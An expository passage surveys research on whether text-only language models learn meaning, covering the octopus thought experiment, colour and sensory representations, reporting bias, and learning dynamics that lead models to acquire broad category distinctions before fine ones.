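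The fifth step looks weaker now than it did in 2020. When Bender and Koller described the bear to GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but books and websites contain plenty of such advice, which a model could adapt without connecting the word "bear" to any animal. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) questions the story itself, arguing that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication.

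The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Bender and Koller support with two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing the programs' output, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller intend both tests to be unfair, since the training data lack the information that the tests require.

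Real Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning, though they count such evidence as more than form. The assertions that Merrill and colleagues studied provide similar evidence. They are enough to determine which expressions are equal, but only in some languages. How much a learner can infer from form therefore depends on the language and on what people write in it.

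### Structure, reference and experience

Whether the octopus lacks meaning depends on what "meaning" includes. Someone blind from birth may know that orange is more like red than like green, and may use the word "orange" for the same colour as everyone else. This person has the structure of the concept (its relations to other concepts) and can refer to the colour, but has never experienced seeing it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

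In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that structure is the most important part of meaning. A postage stamp, in their example, could be microscopic, be larger than a house or exist only online, so no list of objects we have seen can define the concept. What makes something a stamp is its relation to payment, letters and delivery. The view that a concept's meaning lies in such relations is called conceptual role theory. Some words, such as "justice", don't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't, because no such machine is possible.

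On this view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like, but it may have much of the rest. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who didn't know that water is H₂O. Those people couldn't have identified water by its chemical composition, but the word still had meaning for them.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain that text might reveal these relations because people's concepts influence what they write. A learner can try to infer the concepts from the writing, just as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data don't show zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around where a zinc ion belongs. This is good evidence that a network can infer a hidden cause from its effects. Inferring concepts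 from text may be harder, because writers choose what to mention, while the laws of physics apply to every protein.

A stronger claim is that structure can identify the objects that words name. Suppose a reader learns from a text the distance between each pair of three named towns, which are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, and then finds an unlabelled map with three dots at the same distances. Only one way of assigning the names to the dots fits. If the towns were all 4 kilometres apart, all six ways would fit. Relations can therefore connect words to things without labelled examples, if the structure is irregular enough and the relations between the words match those between the things.

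This seriously challenges Bender and Koller's example of the text and the photographs, because a learner might match the structure of one to that of the other. Piantadosi and Hill point to systems that already do something similar with two languages, aligning their word vectors without a list of which words correspond and then translating between them. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They could instead say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The octopus has neither photographs nor a second language to compare, so it is in a worse position than either learner.

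Reference may not depend on what the learner knows. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare ants whose tracks happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano comes from one short article, which wrongly credited Peano with a theorem that Gödel proved. That belief fits Gödel better, so it can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the connection comes from the word's history, which runs through other speakers back to Peano.

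The same goes for people who can't distinguish elms from beeches. If one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, which shows that "beech" still refers to beeches. The words a language model learns from human writing have the same kind of history, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. They note that Bender and Koller ask a different question, whether a model can learn the relation between words and things rather than whether its words have that relation, so both pairs could be right.

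Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the way Luke does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a reference requires a deferential intention, which is an intention to use the word for whatever others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that such an intention may be necessary, but they think it need only be implicit, like those we ascribe to small children. They don't claim to know whether models have it.

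This dispute does little to settle which latent concepts a model acquires, because the history of the word "Peano" is the same whatever the model's activations contain. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a more relevant question: whether the internal vectors of a text-only model can be about dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in language.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes one reply to the sceptics, which is to settle the question by studying what models represent. The experiments below study the structure of those representations. They don't test whether models have experiences, and even a perfect match in structure would leave that open.

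### Colour words and the colours people see

Colour is a convenient test case because vision scientists have measured its structure. The CIELAB system gives each colour three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models trained only on text arrange colour words in a similar way.

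They used a study in which 51 people named each of 330 coloured chips. For each of the 18 most common colour names, they calculated the average position of the chips given that name. They then obtained a vector for each name from three similar models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, by averaging each model's activations over 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red". The sentences were the same for every colour and described objects that come in many colours.

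In their cleaner comparison, the researchers ranked pairs of colours by similarity, once according to the model and once according to CIELAB. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. A score of 0.24 means the two rankings put about 62% of comparisons in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. However, fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, also scored 0.23.

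Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of the chips. After subtracting the result for shuffled coordinates, the map explained up to 76% of the variation for BERT and 78% for ELECTRA. Counts of the words that occur near each colour name did almost as well, at 70% to 72%.

These higher figures are harder to interpret because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people gave it. Suppose 40 people called one chip "blue" and 11 called it "purple", while 30 called its neighbour "blue" and 21 called it "purple". The two chips would get similar vectors even if the vectors for "blue" and "purple" were arbitrary. Some of the structure of colour space may therefore have come from the people looking at the chips. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't control for this, since it also separates neighbouring chips. The comparison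 of rankings uses one vector for each name, which avoids the problem.

How well the models matched human perception also varied with how people use colour words. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and other research has found that people communicate about warm colours more efficiently. It was worse for colour names that tend to occur in set combinations, as "white" does in "white wine", and better for names that occur in a wider range of grammatical roles. These models had learned something about how colours look, but only to the extent that differences between colours affect how people use their names.

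Even a rough structure could help a model that later receives a few labelled examples. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Patel and Pavlick in which a few examples linking words to things were enough for language models to align their own structure with the real one. Similarly, in the example of the towns, labelling one dot on the map would reduce the possible assignments from six to two.

### Maps, dates and mirror images

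Space is easier to describe in words than colour, and researchers have found more precise knowledge of it in language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They trained linear probes to read the locations or dates from the models' activations, and the probes also worked on names and headlines they hadn't been trained on.

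These results show that the models had organised a lot of geography and history in a form that a simple probe can extract. They are weaker evidence that the models inferred a map from scattered remarks. Encyclopaedias print coordinates and dates, so these variables aren't strictly latent. A model could also place most cities roughly by knowing which country they are in. The general weakness of probe evidence also applies here.

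In principle, scattered remarks in text could be enough to reconstruct a map. If a text gave the distance between every pair of towns, a reader could work out their layout, although rotating or mirroring the map would leave every distance unchanged. Remarks about which towns lie north or east of others would rule out most of the rotated and mirrored versions.

Text alone can't fix which side "left" names. In a mirror image of the whole world, people would use "left" for the side we call right, but they would write exactly the same sentences as we do, so a reader couldn't work out from any amount of text which world it came from. In Jin and Rinard's terms, the side that "left" names is a free outcome if mirror worlds are among the allowed hypotheses. Exchanging left and right turns in their robot world produced a similar mirror image. If Mandelkern and Linzen's view is correct, a model's word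 "left" could still refer to the same side as ours, because of the people who used the word before.

### Yellow bananas and reporting bias

People rarely write that a banana is yellow, because their readers already know it. They are more likely to mention the colour if the banana is green. This difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it is called reporting bias. Bender and Koller give the similar example of four-legged dogs, which are far more common than the phrase "four-legged dog" is in text.

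Colour frequencies in text can be misleading when writers mention unusual colours more often than typical ones. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. The text will then describe 9 bananas as yellow and 30 as green. A model that matched these frequencies would predict the text very well, but it would complete "the banana was" with "green" more than three times as often as with "yellow", even though yellow bananas are nine times as common.

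The same text could come from a world with about 231 yellow bananas and 769 green ones, where writers mention the colour of 3.9% of all bananas. Reporting bias is therefore another case in which text may not determine a hidden variable. To recover the true proportion, a learner would need to know how writers decide what to mention.

Because people leave out the typical colours of things, text-only models should make more mistakes about these than about colours that vary, such as those of cars and shirts. More text of the same kind shouldn't correct the mistakes, since the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Texts that state the obvious, such as children's books and dictionaries, should be unusually useful. So should indirect evidence, such as a remark that someone waited for the bananas to turn yellow. A model that could use such remarks would infer typical colours despite misleading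 raw frequencies.

Reporting bias is also a reason the results on colour names don't settle what models learn about the colours of objects. Abdou and colleagues deliberately chose objects that come in many colours. A model could accurately represent how similar yellow, orange and green are and still get the colour of bananas wrong, and the reverse is also possible.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

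Xu and colleagues went far beyond colour, comparing models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, don't concern particular senses or movements. Six are sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concern movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

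The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. On most of the seven general scales, the models' ratings correlated above 0.50 with the average human ratings. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and movement.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared single runs of a model with single participants. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed less with a person than two people agreed with each other:

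| Model | Training | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A further analysis combined the scales in each group to find which words were similar, such as "pasta" and "noodles". For the two OpenAI models, the similarity to humans was only slightly lower for the senses than for the general scales (0.13 standard deviations), but much lower for movement (1.87). For the two Google models, it was much lower for both the senses (2.46) and movement (2.24), with no significant difference between the two.

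Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision. The improvement extended to touch, which suggests that some knowledge carries over from one sense to another. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its access to images, and in the table Gemini does no better than the text-only GPT-3.5. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with images and once without.

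Reporting bias may explain part of the gap, since writers often say that a flower smells sweet but hardly ever describe what their torso does as they bend down to it. If so, the difficulty with movement comes from what people choose to write rather than from a general barrier between text and the body. The models may also have learned more than their ratings showed, because the study measured only the ratings they wrote and did not examine their activations. Even perfect ratings would have shown only that a model knew how people describe their experiences.

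### The look and sound of words

A text-only model receives text as tokens, so it can't see the shapes of letters any more than it can see the colour of a banana. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) introduced H-TEST, a set of tasks that test knowledge of the physical form of text. GPT-3.5 did badly, while GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, did much better.

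The paper's further experiments didn't support the simple explanation for this result, that models need vision to learn about the form of words. Training on images didn't automatically improve a model's results, and extra training on spelling didn't help GPT-3.5. The paper could not identify what had made the tasks solvable for the newer models, and the claim in its title is stronger than a comparison between two commercial systems can establish.

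Speech contains much that writing omits, including the speaker's tone and rhythm. Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues compared BERT with HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech without transcripts, in *From Words to Waves*. They averaged HuBERT's activations over each spoken word, so that both models had one vector per word occurrence. They then used the clustering method of Dalvi and colleagues to sort each model's vectors into 600 clusters per layer, and compared the clusters with linguistic categories, again requiring a 90% match.

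One of BERT's clusters contained nationalities and ethnic groups. One of HuBERT's contained names that begin with the "J" sound in "John", and another contained names that end like "Clinton". BERT's clusters matched linguistic categories, such as word endings and parts of speech, from the early layers onwards. HuBERT's began to match them only in the middle layers, and fewer matched overall. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that a speech model has to use much of its capacity for sounds and differences between speakers.

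The comparison somewhat favours text, because the categories come from the study of written words. It shows that HuBERT organises words less by grammar and meaning, but it doesn't measure the information about speech that HuBERT captures and BERT can't. Both models also have to infer information missing from their input. To group "George" with "John" by sound, a text-only model would have to learn about pronunciation from rhymes, misspellings and dictionaries, while a speech model gets the resemblance directly from the audio.

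Ersoy and colleagues then trained larger versions of both models to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT and HuBERT were about equally accurate on positive sentences (95.0% and 93.3%), but BERT was more accurate on negative ones (93.2% and 87.5%). The researchers suggest that negative feeling in speech depends more on intonation, which is harder to learn. However, a speech synthesiser read out the sentences, and it may not have used the intonation of a person expressing negative feeling. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether real speech conveys feelings that are missing from text.

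### Do text and image models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world, because the same world gives rise to all of the data. Text about bananas and photographs of bananas, for example, both exist because bananas do. They compared language models and vision models on captioned pictures by checking whether captions that are close together in a language model belong to pictures that are close together in a vision model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, although the agreement was far from complete.

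The theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't predict that a language model and a vision model will have similar representations, because the two have different inputs and usually different tasks. If their representations are similar anyway, an obvious candidate explanation is that both models' training data come from the same world.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses the idea to answer Bender and Koller. It reviews findings that researchers can map word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concepts, and concludes that representations learned without any sensory input can contain meaning. This is a good argument that text-only models have some of the structure of visual concepts, but it is less clear that it helps Bender and Koller's octopus, which lacks connections between words and things. If researchers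 fit the map to matched pairs of words and pictures, they have already supplied some of those connections. The map's success on new pairs is still informative, because a map fitted to a few examples wouldn't work on new ones if the two structures were unrelated.

The shared structure may also come partly from human choices rather than from the world. Many vision models learn from categories that people chose and named, and photographers, like writers, select what they find interesting. A strict test would train a vision model without labels on pictures nobody had selected, then match it to a text-only model without using any image-text pairs.

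A single network that processes both text and images may still treat them differently. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the models had to name a yellow cube. A model that goes by shape will answer "dax", and one that goes by colour will answer "fep". Both answers fit the examples, so the choice reveals the model's inductive bias.

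Overall, the models preferred shape, as people do. In the tasks with invented names, the preference was stronger with photographs of the objects than with written descriptions. But in an odd-one-out task, GPT-4o and Claude tended to choose by shape more often with text. Mentioning colour before shape in a description also made the models more likely to choose by colour.

Allen and colleagues suggest that this could be a reasonable inference from how people write. A photograph of a cube always shows its colour, so viewers can't tell from it whether the colour matters. A writer who mentions the colour, and mentions it first, probably considers it relevant. If this explanation is right, the models have learned something about writers' purposes as well as about cubes, and so they draw different conclusions from a sentence about an object than from a picture of it.

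## Why broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

A preference for naming objects by shape rather than colour can come from the training data, the architecture or the training method. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Networks trained this way learn some patterns in the data much sooner than others. For simple networks, researchers can calculate the order exactly. When the data describe things that fall into categories and subcategories, these networks usually learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, first.

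### How a two-layer network learns a pattern

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) sought to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. They analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as being able to fly. The network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks have between layers. Two such tables can't compute anything that a single table couldn't, but they learn differently.

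The training data form a table showing which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition again splits the table into patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. A pattern's strength s is its singular value. In a small data set with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates the animals from the plants. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

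If the weights start out small and random, the network learns each pattern almost independently of the others. Let a(t) be the strength the pattern has reached in the network after training for time t, starting from a small value a₀. Then

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ sets the pace of training and is smaller when the learning rate is higher.

This is an S-shaped curve. The network's output depends on the product of a weight in the first table and a weight in the second, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, neither changes much. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until a(t) gets close to s and growth slows because little error is left to correct. In the early stage the pattern grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a pattern twice as strong in the data grows at twice the rate. The time to learn a pattern is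 therefore roughly proportional to 1/s.

A network with a single table of weights lacks this feedback. It closes the same fraction of each pattern's remaining gap in each unit of time, so strong and weak patterns are learned at the same relative rate. The order of learning is therefore an inductive bias that depends on the network having more than one layer as well as on the data.

The derivation assumes a small learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues confirmed the curve in simulations. In earlier simulations, a more complicated, nonlinear network also learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

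### Dog, cat, rose and tulip

Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply this analysis to next-token prediction, using sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". A smaller example of the same kind has four subjects and six attributes. The two animals share one attribute, the two plants share another, and each organism has one of its own. As before, a 1 means that the word follows the context:

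| | moves | has leaves | barks | purrs | has thorns | grows from a bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first step is to subtract each column's average. In the "moves" column, dog and cat now have ½ and the plants have −½. In the "barks" column, dog has ¾ and the other three words have −¼.

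The distinction between animals and plants gives dog and cat a weight of ½ and rose and tulip a weight of −½, since the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. The weighted sums of the six columns are 1, −1, ½, ½, −½ and −½. Their squares add up to 3, so the singular value, which measures the strength of the distinction, is √3, or about 1.73. For dog against cat, the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2, with zero for the plants. Only the "barks" and "purrs" columns contribute, and the singular value is 1. Rose against tulip also has a singular value of 1. The broad distinction is stronger because all six contexts contribute to it, while only two contribute to each fine distinction.

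If every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001, the formula gives the following progress towards its final strength:

| Training time, in units of τ | Animal against plant, two layers | Dog against cat, two layers | Either distinction, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

After three units of time, the two-layer network has nearly finished learning to tell animals from plants but has made little progress on telling dogs from cats. A smaller starting strength delays learning of both distinctions and makes each transition shorter relative to the wait before it.

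Learning broad distinctions first also produces temporary mistakes. After "The organism that barks is", the correct centred score for "cat" is −¼. But barking is evidence of being an animal, so the animal pattern alone would give both "dog" and "cat" a score of ¼. In the two-layer network, the score for "cat" therefore rises to about 0.13 before the dog-against-cat pattern brings it down. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from seeing a worm. A one-layer network never makes these errors, because each of its scores moves steadily towards the correct value.

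### Strong patterns need not be broad ones

The equation for the learning curve includes the strength of a pattern but not its breadth. To link the two, Saxe and colleagues generated data by a process resembling evolution, in which features pass down the branches of a family tree and occasionally change. In the resulting data, items with a more recent common ancestor share more features, and the broadest splits always have the largest singular values.

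A different pattern of similarity between items can change this order. People usually find it easier to learn and use names at a middle level, such as "bird", than broader names such as "animal" or narrower ones such as "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that if the categories at a middle level are unusually different from one another, the distinctions between them can have the largest singular values, and a network would then learn them first.

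We can also change the order by adding contexts about the organisms' owners to the four-organism corpus. Suppose Anna owns and has photographed the dog and the rose, while Ben owns and has photographed the cat and the tulip. With the four new contexts, such as "The organism that Anna owns is", the distinction between Anna's organisms and Ben's becomes the strongest pattern, with a singular value of √5. The animal–plant distinction stays at √3 and comes second. Both distinctions divide the four words into two pairs, but more contexts now support the one based on ownership. Gradient descent favours the distinction that the most contexts support, which need not be the most fundamental one in biology.

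### From toy sentences to language models

A transformer is more than two tables of weights, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis make several assumptions to apply the result to next-token prediction. They replace the network that reads the context with a list of vectors, one for each distinct context, and let training adjust every vector freely. The only other parameters are the word vectors. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words.

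Under these assumptions and with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the vectors keep growing as training continues, but their directions settle. The final arrangement depends only on which words ever follow which contexts, not on how often they do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis treat the patterns in the centred table as a good approximation of this arrangement. They support this with proofs for symmetrical cases and experiments for the rest.

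The result about the order of learning also assumes a squared loss, which is the total squared difference between the model's scores and the centred table. This loss is easier to analyse because the patterns don't interfere with one another. If the patterns start with very small strengths, each one appears abruptly, at a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is its singular value. Nobody has proved the equivalent for cross-entropy. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's cross-entropy simulations, the strengths grew without limit instead of levelling off, but the patterns with the largest singular values still grew first.

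They also trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms and checked which groups of words it had learned to predict after which attributes. After 20 passes through the data, it could tell animal contexts from plant contexts. Finer distinctions, such as living in water, developed between the 40th and the 200th pass. This is encouraging because a transformer computes its context vectors instead of adjusting each one separately. But the corpus had a clean hierarchy and a single sentence template, so the experiment doesn't show how often broad distinctions come first in ordinary prose. A better test would add text with a known taxonomy to the training data of a realistic model.

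The assumption of free context vectors also removes an important source of similarity between contexts, their shared tokens. If every context has its own adjustable vector, "The organism that barks is" and "The organism that barks loudly is" start out no more alike than any other two contexts, and they can become similar only by sharing next words. In a transformer, they would be similar from the start because they contain most of the same tokens.

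### When every context occurs only once

Short contexts often share next words, but long ones rarely do, because almost any 50-word passage appears only once in a corpus and so has only one recorded next word. If every context has one next word and all next words are equally common, the singular values of the centred table are all the same, so no pattern in it is stronger than another. Theory and experiments on classifiers predict that with enough training the vectors for different answers will then end up equally far apart, which is called neural collapse, so a red circle would be no closer to a red square than to a blue star.

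Yet language models do represent such similarities. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) investigates why, using three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The model must answer with one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each number occurs only once, so no input repeats. The colour red is a latent factor, because the inputs mention only particular shades of it and the model is given no indication that the labels "red circle" and "red square" are related.

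Zhao and colleagues compared the similarities among a model's final vectors with two predictions, one in which similarity depends on how many latent factors two inputs share, and one in which it depends only on whether they have the same label. Around the 30th pass through the data, the similarities closely matched the first prediction, in some models almost perfectly. By the 10,000th pass they had moved towards the second. The early match remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same label, so it wasn't simply a result of those inputs clustering together.

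The other two languages gave similar results. In one, the hidden categories of a subject and a verb determine which objects can follow, and some categories are much more common than others. In the other, the position of words in a bracketed tree determines which earlier word restricts the answer. The latent structure lasted longer in the tree language, especially in networks with vectors of only 8 or 16 numbers. In larger networks, the early structure was usually stronger and collapsed more completely. A lack of room for anything else therefore can't explain the early structure in the colour and shape language.

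A simpler model helps explain why the structure appears. It adds up the vectors of the input's tokens, rescales the sum to length one and compares it with a fixed vector for each label. Suppose all red inputs share a token. On the first step of training, red circles pull that token's vector towards the label "red circle" and red squares pull it towards "red square", so an input containing the token moves partly towards all the red labels. Zhao and colleagues prove that, apart from a small error, an input's movement towards another label is proportional to the number of latent factors it shares with that label. With 100 examples per label, a red circle moves towards its own label with a weight of 201, towards each label that shares its colour or shape with a weight of 100, and towards the others with a weight of zero.

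The proof covers only the first step of training. It assumes that the model starts with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, and that its input vectors have similar lengths and barely point towards the right labels. A second theorem shows that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the latent structure has disappeared and all labels are equally far apart. Without the rescaling, the structure would survive.

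It's unclear whether real language models ever reach the later stage. The toy models were trained on the same 800 to 10,000 examples thousands of times, whereas large language models are typically trained on most of their text once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave this question for future work. They also note that short contexts in real text recur with different continuations, and that these contexts might provide structure that longer ones build on. In their layer-by-layer measurements, collapse was most visible near the output, and earlier layers could retain more of the latent structure. A probe on a middle layer might therefore find a concept that had faded from the final one.

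The experiment broadens the explanation for why gradient descent learns categories. Contexts can become similar because they share next words, as in the four-organism table, or because they share tokens that push the model in related directions. This does not establish whether the model also gives colour and shape separate directions.

### Taxonomies in word co-occurrence

We built a hierarchy into the four-organism corpus. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) tests whether ordinary English contains enough hierarchy, using WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones. For example, its links lead from "owl" to "bird", then to "animal" and "organism". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

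One study measured how much more often two words appear near each other than expected from their individual frequencies. On average, this excess fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet. In a small tree of organisms, each additional link reduced the fitted measure by about 71%.

If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, the patterns follow from the tree's symmetry. In a tree where organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all distances unchanged, so some patterns must give plants one sign and animals the opposite one. The same argument applies to birds and fish within the animal branch. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the strongest split higher up the tree is at least as strong as the strongest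 split further down. With the exponential curve they fitted to the organism tree, the split between plants and animals is about 1.5 times as strong as the split between birds and fish.

They then looked for these patterns in real word vectors, using 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They compared the predicted patterns with those in vectors from word2vec, an older method based on which words occur close together. The match was much better than when they shuffled the words. It was also better than chance for the stored token vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, both for living things and across many other topics.

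Park and colleagues had earlier found that the direction from a general concept to a more specific one tends to be at right angles to the direction for the general concept. Moving from "animal" to "bird", for instance, adds information without changing how strongly the vector indicates an animal. They explain this arrangement by its usefulness, since it lets a model change the kind of animal while still representing an animal. But Nava and Wyart reproduced nearly the same angles using only their fitted co-occurrence curve. The arrangement may still be useful to the model, but its existence is not evidence that training selected it for that reason.

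This study examines only the final vectors, not when a model learned each distinction. Together with the learning curve, its results suggest that models trained on English should also learn to distinguish animals from plants before birds from fish. That inference combines two theories with different assumptions, and Nava and Wyart acknowledge that nobody has yet extended theirs to transformer training.

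### Rare but important concepts

The difference between blueberries and deadly nightshade is vital to someone picking berries. But if few contexts in the corpus distinguish them, the pattern is weak and the model will learn it late in training.

With noisy data, a network may not learn a weak pattern at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of k items that share f features, hidden in a collection of K items and F features. Each of the shared features occurs with probability p in the category's items, and all other combinations of item and feature occur with probability q. They define the category's coherence as

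C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × kf / √(KF)

and show that if C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. Suppose the first factor equals 1 and the collection has 1,000 items and 1,600 features. A category of 40 items with 40 shared features has a coherence of 1.26, which is just enough. One with 20 items and 40 features has a coherence of 0.63, so the chance variation in the data drowns it out. Saxe and colleagues consider the threshold surprisingly low, since a category can be learnable while covering only 4% of the items. But nothing in the formula allows for how much the category matters to anyone.

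Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the effect of rarity in a small image classifier. They trained it on two common handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each, and two rare ones, with 10 examples of each. The singular values are about 3.2 for the distinction between the two common digits, 2.3 for common against rare, and 1 for the two rare digits. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 13 of training. It learned to recognise the rare ones only gradually, and still confused them with each other at step 55.

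If each common example counts a tenth as much in the loss, all the singular values become equal, and in simulations the network then learned every distinction at the same time. This would be difficult to do with ordinary text, because someone would first have to know which contexts contain the rare but important concept.

The vectors in real language models usually have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such models learn only the strongest patterns. In a preliminary simulation with three dimensions and the squared loss, the model learned only the three strongest patterns. If large models behave similarly, they would never learn some weak distinctions, however long they were trained.

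A model doesn't necessarily learn concepts in the order of how often people mention them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tracked when models acquired various concepts during pretraining, including criteria for good writing. Across 1,270 fitted measures, the point of acquisition had no correlation with how often the concept's name appeared in the training data. "Active voice", for example, came late although its vocabulary is common. This doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the strength of a pattern depends on how many contexts share continuations, and people can use the active voice without naming it. But it does rule out the simplest way to predict the order from a corpus, which is to count how often each concept is named. Measuring the patterns themselves in a large corpus would be much harder.

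### Directions without names

Even in the four-organism corpus, where each pattern seems to have an obvious meaning, the interpretation is partly a matter of choice. The dog-against-cat and rose-against-tulip patterns are equally strong, so any mixture of them is an equally valid pattern. One mixture contrasts dog and rose with cat and tulip, which corresponds to nothing in biology. The mathematics determines the set of possible mixtures, but nothing in it favors the two distinctions that people would name.

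This problem is worse in real text, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis look for meaning in combinations of patterns. They tried this on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, reducing each collection to 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Every word has a positive or negative weight in each pattern, so the signs of its weights in the five strongest patterns place it in one of 32 possible groups. In the stories, one group consisted of past-tense verbs and another of proper names. In the Wikipedia articles, there were groups of months and numbers.

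The groups also became more specific as the researchers added patterns. In the stories, the first two patterns together picked out verbs, the third separated past tense from present, and the fifth helped separate forms ending in "-ing" from other present-tense verbs. This fits the idea that broad distinctions are stronger, though here they are grammatical. The evidence is less systematic than these examples suggest, because many of the groups had no clear meaning and the researchers judged the others by their most typical words. They also found interpretable groups in GPT-2's word vectors with the same method, but this doesn't show the order in which GPT-2 learned them.

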